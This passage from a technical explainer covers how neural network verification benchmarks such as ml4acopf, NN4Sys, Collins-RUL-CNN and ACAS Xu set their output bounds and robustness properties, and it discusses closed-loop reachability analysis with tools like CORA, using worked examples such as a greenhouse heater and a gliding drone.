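| The value of one or more outputs | cGAN, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, Collins-RUL-CNN, TLL Verify Bench, SAT ReLU, cersyve | 9 |
| The label | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs Recognition, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, dist-shift, safeNLP, CORA, MetaRoom | 9 |
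| Both | ACAS Xu, Relusplitter, Yolo | 3 |
| Not stated | SoundnessBench | 1 |

A few of these placements are debatable. NN4Sys and Collins-RUL-CNN also include monotonicity properties, which describe how an output changes when inputs shift in one direction. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a controller, which is expressed as limits on the value of a function. In Yolo, an object detector must keep finding the same object with a confidence above a threshold, so each property combines a label with a bound. Relusplitter reuses properties from ACAS Xu and from image classifiers.

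Output bounds and unchanged labels are the subject of equally many benchmarks, but labels probably account for more individual properties, because safeNLP alone has 1,080 of them. For comparison, the winning tool settled 2,575 properties in the whole regular track, which includes safeNLP.

The two groups also differ in input size. Five of the nine output-value benchmarks use networks with at most six inputs, and none has more than 800, while most of the label benchmarks classify images with thousands of pixel values. An engineer can often say what a controller should output when a few physical quantities lie in given ranges, but nobody can write such a rule for thousands of pixels.

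### Limits from engineering

The electricity-grid networks in the ml4acopf benchmark take the demand for power around the grid as input and propose a way to supply it. The benchmark has one property for each of four types of constraint:

- The power entering each node of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- The flow on each transmission line stays within the line's limits.
- Each generator's output stays within the generator's limits.
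- Each voltage stays within its limits.

The last three constraints are plain output-interval properties, with bounds that come from the equipment. The first is a law of physics that requires two quantities to be exactly equal. A network that predicts continuous quantities will almost never achieve that, so someone has to decide how large an imbalance to tolerate. The benchmark allows a small violation of all four constraints, and each property sets an upper limit on the worst violation.

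Bounds can also come from experience with a machine. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from sensor readings over time. Its "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever certain readings lie in given ranges. For example, an engineer might require an estimate below 50 hours whenever ten readings in a row show severe vibration.

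The other two types of property in this benchmark apply around single data points, and a script generates them from randomly chosen test inputs. One type lets between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40% and limits the effect on the estimate. The other tests how the estimate responds to steady shifts of 5% to 20%. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition kept all three types.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows how to write the local kind of requirement as a single limit. Let l(X) and u(X) be the lowest and highest acceptable outputs around a reference input X. At another input Z, the worst breach over all outputs i is

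g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

The property holds if g never exceeds 0 for any Z within, say, 5% of X. Suppose a network estimates 200 hours at X and the limits are l = 180 and u = 220. An output of 215 gives g = −5, which is acceptable, and an output of 230 gives g = 10, which is a violation. The formula turns any number of two-sided intervals into one upper limit, but someone still has to choose how far l and u lie from the reference output.

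The remaining-life estimator was also the test case for *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. The estimator supports maintenance on the ground. According to EASA, the project demonstrated that formal methods can supply evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's certification objectives. The report recommends no particular tool, and EASA lists scalability as the main challenge. EASA also planned to use the results in a two-year research project launched in May 2022. EASA says that a consortium including Airbus Protect used that project to look for concrete ways to meet the agency's machine learning objectives.

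Aviation engineers use the word "robustness" differently from the literature on classifiers. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses "stability" for a network's response to small disturbances around its training data and "robustness" for its response to inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, likewise list stability and monotonicity as the estimator's requirements, although the competition's description of the same benchmark calls the stability requirement "robustness".

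These requirements are meant to hold for every input, but the proofs cover only some inputs. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces each global requirement with local properties around the points of a test set. It then combines a method that computes sound output bounds with a search for counterexamples by simulation. It leaves to future work how well the local properties approximate the global requirement, so an estimator could satisfy the local properties around every test point and still violate the global requirement between them.

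### A tolerance around a known answer

Bounds are easier to justify when the correct output is known for every input in the region. NN4Sys includes networks that serve as database indexes. Each network predicts a record's position from its key, and the database then searches around the prediction.

Suppose the records with keys 7,000 and 7,010 are at positions 500 and 501, with no key in between, and the search covers 100 positions on either side of the prediction. The network must then output between 400 and 600 for the first key and between 401 and 601 for the second. Requiring an output in [401, 600] for every key from 7,000 to 7,010 satisfies both requirements. A NN4Sys specification for an index is a collection of such pairs of input and output intervals.

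Proving the whole collection guarantees that the search will never miss a record. The database contains the right answers, so nobody has to guess them. But the bounds stop being valid when the data change. Inserting 200 records near the start of the database moves every later record by 200 positions, so the old proof is no longer useful for them.

The cGAN benchmark sets a tolerance around a less certain answer. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from that image. The property allows the requested distance to vary over a small range and requires the estimate to stay in a slightly wider range with the same centre.

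If the requested distance lies in [19, 21] and the estimate must lie in [18, 22], the property permits an error of up to 3, because a request for 19 may produce an estimate of 22. This maximum is the sum of the two intervals' half-widths. A proof of the property shows only that the generator and the discriminator agree to within that error. If both learned the same mistake about distance, the image could show the vehicle in the wrong place and the property would still hold.

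### Agreement with a simpler model

The LinearizeNN benchmark takes its bounds from another model of the same controller. The controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark attaches it to a network that generates the images, so that the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

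The creators had approximated this network with a set of linear formulas, one for each region of the input space. In each region, the property requires

Ax + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U_ub,

where Ax + b is the linear formula and U_lb and U_ub are the lower and upper limits on its error.

For example, the greenhouse heater's power falls from 3 kW at 20 °C to 0 at 30 °C, so a linear model of it is 3 − 0.3(t − 20). The model is exact at both ends, but at 26 °C it predicts 1.2 kW when the heater is already off. The error, f(t) minus the model, therefore ranges from −1.2 to 0, and the property holds with U_lb = −1.2 and U_ub = 0.

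Such a proof lets engineers use the simple model in place of the network in later analysis. If an engineer shows that the aircraft stays on the taxiway for every steering command within the linear model's error bound, then it also stays there under the network's commands. The proof of agreement does not show that these commands are good, because a network that steers off the taxiway can agree perfectly with a linear model that does the same.

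### Numbers chosen to make a test

Some bounds serve only to test verifiers. TLL Verify Bench consists of randomly generated networks with two inputs and one output. For each network, the benchmark's creator drew a random number and a random direction, so a property might require the output to be at most 0.7 or at least 0.7 over the whole input region. The creator used sample outputs to help place about half of these numbers inside the network's output range and half outside it.

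This procedure makes most of the properties false. A number inside the output range is false as either an upper or a lower bound, because some outputs lie above it and some below. A number outside the range is false as one kind of bound and true as the other. About ¾ of the properties should have counterexamples. The networks don't control any system, so these results have no bearing on safety.

Benchmarks that describe real systems can also contain test values. In ml4acopf, the limits on lines, generators and voltages come from the grid, but the benchmark's creators set the permitted violation. They adjusted it and the size of the changes in demand according to whether projected gradient descent, a simple attack, could easily find a counterexample. The finished benchmark resists the version of the attack they used.

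Suppose the attack can push the imbalance at some node to 3 megawatts. The threshold then has to be above 3, even if the grid's operators would accept no more than 1. A verifier that proves a limit of 3.5 has done something difficult, because simple attacks had failed to settle the question. But the proof does not show that the prediction is safe to use, and the attack had already found an input that produces an imbalance the operators would reject. The threshold could also be stricter than necessary, and then a counterexample would be harmless. We therefore learn more from the results about the verifiers than about the grid, and an operator would need to set new thresholds and run the proofs again.

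The remaining-life benchmark raises a similar but smaller doubt. Its if-then properties have several difficulty levels, which depend on the widths of the ranges. At least some of the widths may therefore reflect how hard the properties are to verify rather than what engineers expect of a bearing.

The label benchmarks also select for difficulty, but they do so by discarding images. For CIFAR100, the creators discarded images for which simple bounds already prove robustness. For ViT, they also discarded images on which a strong attack succeeded. The share of remaining images proved robust therefore doesn't reflect how robust the networks are, but each proof still establishes that the label stays the same within the stated radius.

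### What a dataset can supply without an expert

The main practical advantage of unchanged-label robustness is that a program can write the properties from a dataset. For Traffic Signs Recognition, the creators picked three random images for each of three networks and used five radii, which gave 45 properties. The VGGNet16 properties use images from different categories, and a random seed chose which pixels to alter, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 values. Writing these properties required no knowledge of road safety or of the objects in the photographs.

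Bounded-change robustness properties are almost as easy to generate as unchanged-label ones, as the Collins Aerospace script shows. But besides the radius, which is the only number to choose for an unchanged-label property, they need a limit δ on the change in output. Choosing δ sensibly takes some knowledge of what the output is for.

An unchanged-label proof covers only images very close to one test image. ViT allows each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range, which is one grey level. A second photograph of the same scene, taken a moment later, would almost certainly differ by more than that somewhere. Proofs about test images therefore guarantee nothing about new images, but they can support an estimate. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen test images are robust, then about 60% of similar new images probably are too. The competition benchmarks do not support this estimate because their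 images were filtered.

A more realistic kind of disturbance may still be tiny. MetaRoom concerns a camera moving indoors, which is more realistic than independent changes to pixels, but its examples include a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

safeNLP shows how some knowledge of the subject can give a label property a more meaningful region. Its networks classify sentences, including questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. The creators generated reworded versions of each sentence and converted them to vectors of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains these vectors, and every point in it must receive the positive class. A new rewording can still fall outside the box, but the region at least reflects how people vary their questions.

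Properties written by experts can also reveal mistakes that a network makes consistently. Cofer describes tests of a collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, as intended, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A test that checks only whether the label stays unchanged would miss such a mistake if the network made it throughout the encounter.

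### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues had neither a set of labels nor an obvious unsafe zone. Their simulated drone is a few centimetres long and should glide down a straight path that drops one metre for every metre forward. The network takes six inputs: two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, and the horizontal and vertical positions. Its output, which ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, sets how far the centre of mass is from the drone's middle, as a fraction of the drone's length. Larger values pitch the drone down.

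The network learned from simulated flights under a conventional controller, and Kessler and colleagues then wrote five properties for it. The first four depend on a distance y\* from the path:

| Situation | Required output |
|---|---|
| 1. At least y\* above the path | At least 0.187 (pitch down) |
| 2. At least y\* below the path | At most 0.187 (pitch up) |
| 3. Within y\* of the path, at an intermediate pitch angle | Between 0.184 and 0.19 |
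| 4. Above the path by at most y\*, moving fast and pitching down quickly | At most 0.187 (pitch up) |
| 5. Near a training point | Close to the output at that point |

The output bounds are based on the controller's range. The value 0.187 is the middle of that range, and the interval from 0.184 to 0.19 is its middle half. Choosing y\* was harder because the drone has no natural boundary between being on the path and off it. Kessler and colleagues therefore treated y\* as the result, searching for the critical value at which the proof succeeds for each network. In properties 1 and 2, a larger y\* leaves fewer situations to cover and makes the proof easier, so the smallest value that works gives the strictest provable limit.

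This limit was 46 for property 1 with ordinary training and 30 with training for Lipschitz robustness, and it was 42 for property 2 with both. Kessler and colleagues also tested networks trained with a penalty for violating the properties themselves, with y\* set to 2. Two versions of this method gave limits of 30 and 27 for property 1, and both gave 42 for property 2. Even when networks were trained directly for a tolerance of 2, the provable tolerance was more than ten times as wide.

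Some of these proofs may be vacuous. The input region is the box spanned by the training data, in which the horizontal position reaches 41.7. If the vertical position reaches 4.29, the highest starting point in the study's simulation of whole flights, then no point in the box is more than 41.7 + 4.29 ≈ 46 above the path. The ordinary network would then satisfy property 1 at y\* = 46 because almost no input meets the property's condition. The limit of 42 in property 2 could have a similar explanation, since it was the same for all four networks. A verifier reports such a property as proved because a region with no inputs contains no counterexample. Anyone who searches for a provable limit this way should also check how much of the input region meets the property's condition.

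Property 3 failed for every y\*, and property 4 held for every y\*. A well-trained network could also fail property 3. The property requires a moderate command near the path at any speed and rate of rotation within the box, but a drone that is on the path and turning quickly away from it may need a strong correction. The box also contains combinations of position, speed and rotation that would never occur in flight, and just one of these can refute the property.

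### Why bounded commands do not make a vehicle safe

Even a proof with well-chosen bounds covers only one decision by the network. Whether a vehicle stays safe depends on a sequence of decisions and on how the vehicle responds to each. For example, Demarchi and colleagues require the acceleration output by a cruise-control network to stay between −3 and 1. A network that always outputs 1 meets this requirement, even when the car ahead is braking.

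We can see the same thing in the greenhouse once we add a simple model of its temperature. Suppose that it is 0 °C outside and that, in each ten-minute step, the greenhouse loses a tenth of its temperature and gains 0.4 °C for each kilowatt of heating:

next t = 0.9t + 0.4p.

The greenhouse settles at 36 °C if the heater always runs at 9 kW and cools towards freezing if it never runs, though neither overloads the heater's cable. A property that protects the plants has to limit the temperature, which is not an output of the network.

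Closed-loop analysis alternates between the network and a model of the system it controls, often called the plant. It starts from a set of possible states and computes the range of commands the network can give over that set. It then applies these commands to the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

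Suppose that the greenhouse starts between 16 and 20 °C. The original heater network, which requests ½(26 − t) kW in this range, can then request from 3 to 5 kW. Interval arithmetic gives a next temperature of

0.9 · [16, 20] + 0.4 · [3, 5] = [14.4, 18] + [1.2, 2] = [15.6, 20].

The dependency problem makes this range too wide, because the heater gives its highest power when the greenhouse is coldest. If we carry the formula for the power forward instead, the next temperature is 0.7t + 5.2, and the range is [16.4, 19.2].

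| Method | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [16, 20] | [15.6, 20] | [15.24, 20.08] |
| Formula carried forward | [16, 20] | [16.4, 19.2] | [16.68, 18.64] |

The true range shrinks by 30% at each step as the temperature settles, but the computed range grows by 10%. After enough steps, the separate intervals include temperatures that would harm the plants, even though the greenhouse never reaches them. A loose output range can therefore make a closed-loop proof fail even if it is good enough for a single check.

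### Tools and results for closed loops

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 closed-loop benchmarks. Each tool combines a method for bounding networks with a method for bounding the plant, whose state changes continuously between the controller's decisions. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from the methods behind α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error. It also splits the set of starting states when the result is too loose. CORA and JuliaReach propagate other kinds of sets through the network. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

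One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control system. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. At the starting speed of about 30, this requires a gap of about 52, and the actual gap starts between 79 and 100. CORA proved the property in about 3 seconds.

Of 23 instances from the 12 benchmarks, CORA proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for a cart that balances a pole, covers less than 3% of the intended region of starting states, because CORA shrank the range of each of the four quantities to 40% of its intended width. One of the undecided instances concerns a spacecraft docking with another. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew out of control within the 40-second period, as the temperature intervals would have.

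The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long a proof takes. CORA proved that two networks steer the same simulated robot safely around an obstacle. The proof took 412 seconds for the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

A closed-loop verdict also depends on what the model assumes about everything outside the network. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most advisories with more than one acceleration. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found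 violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the same networks but a pilot who always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, only the 19.5 case was safe.

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak proposed a similar benchmark that places the ACAS Xu networks in simulated encounters. These networks output advisories, so closed-loop analysis applies to labels as well as to quantities.

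Kessler and colleagues also used CORA on their drone. They fixed five of the six quantities at the start, let the height vary from 1.43 to 4.29, and required the drone to be within 2 of the path after 20 seconds. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness met this requirement, but the ordinary one did not. They caution that the first network may simply have learned the task better. To get any result, they had to simplify the aerodynamic equations and divide the starting heights into smaller ranges, and some runs took more than eight hours.

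For the network trained for Lipschitz robustness, Marabou's proof about single decisions could guarantee a downward pitch only from 30 above the path, yet CORA's closed-loop proof showed that the same network brings the drone to within 2 of it. The closed-loop proof covers a much narrower set of starting states, and its model of flight rules out the impossible combinations that any proof over the whole box has to include. Its guarantee also ends after 20 seconds, although a real drone could fly for much longer.

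Another approach avoids the time limit by building a model of the controlled system into the network. In the cersyve benchmark, each network combines a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls, and a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states. The property consists of two inequalities on the outputs. The first requires every state in the set to satisfy the safety constraints, and the second requires the system to remain in the set after each step. If both hold everywhere and the model is accurate, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely.

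The accuracy of that model needs separate evidence. LSNC-ReLU, which also concerns stability without a time limit, replaces the equations of motion of a small quadrotor aircraft with a neural network trained to imitate them. This makes the problem easier for verifiers because the whole system then contains only ReLUs. A proof applies to the network, and it carries over to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.
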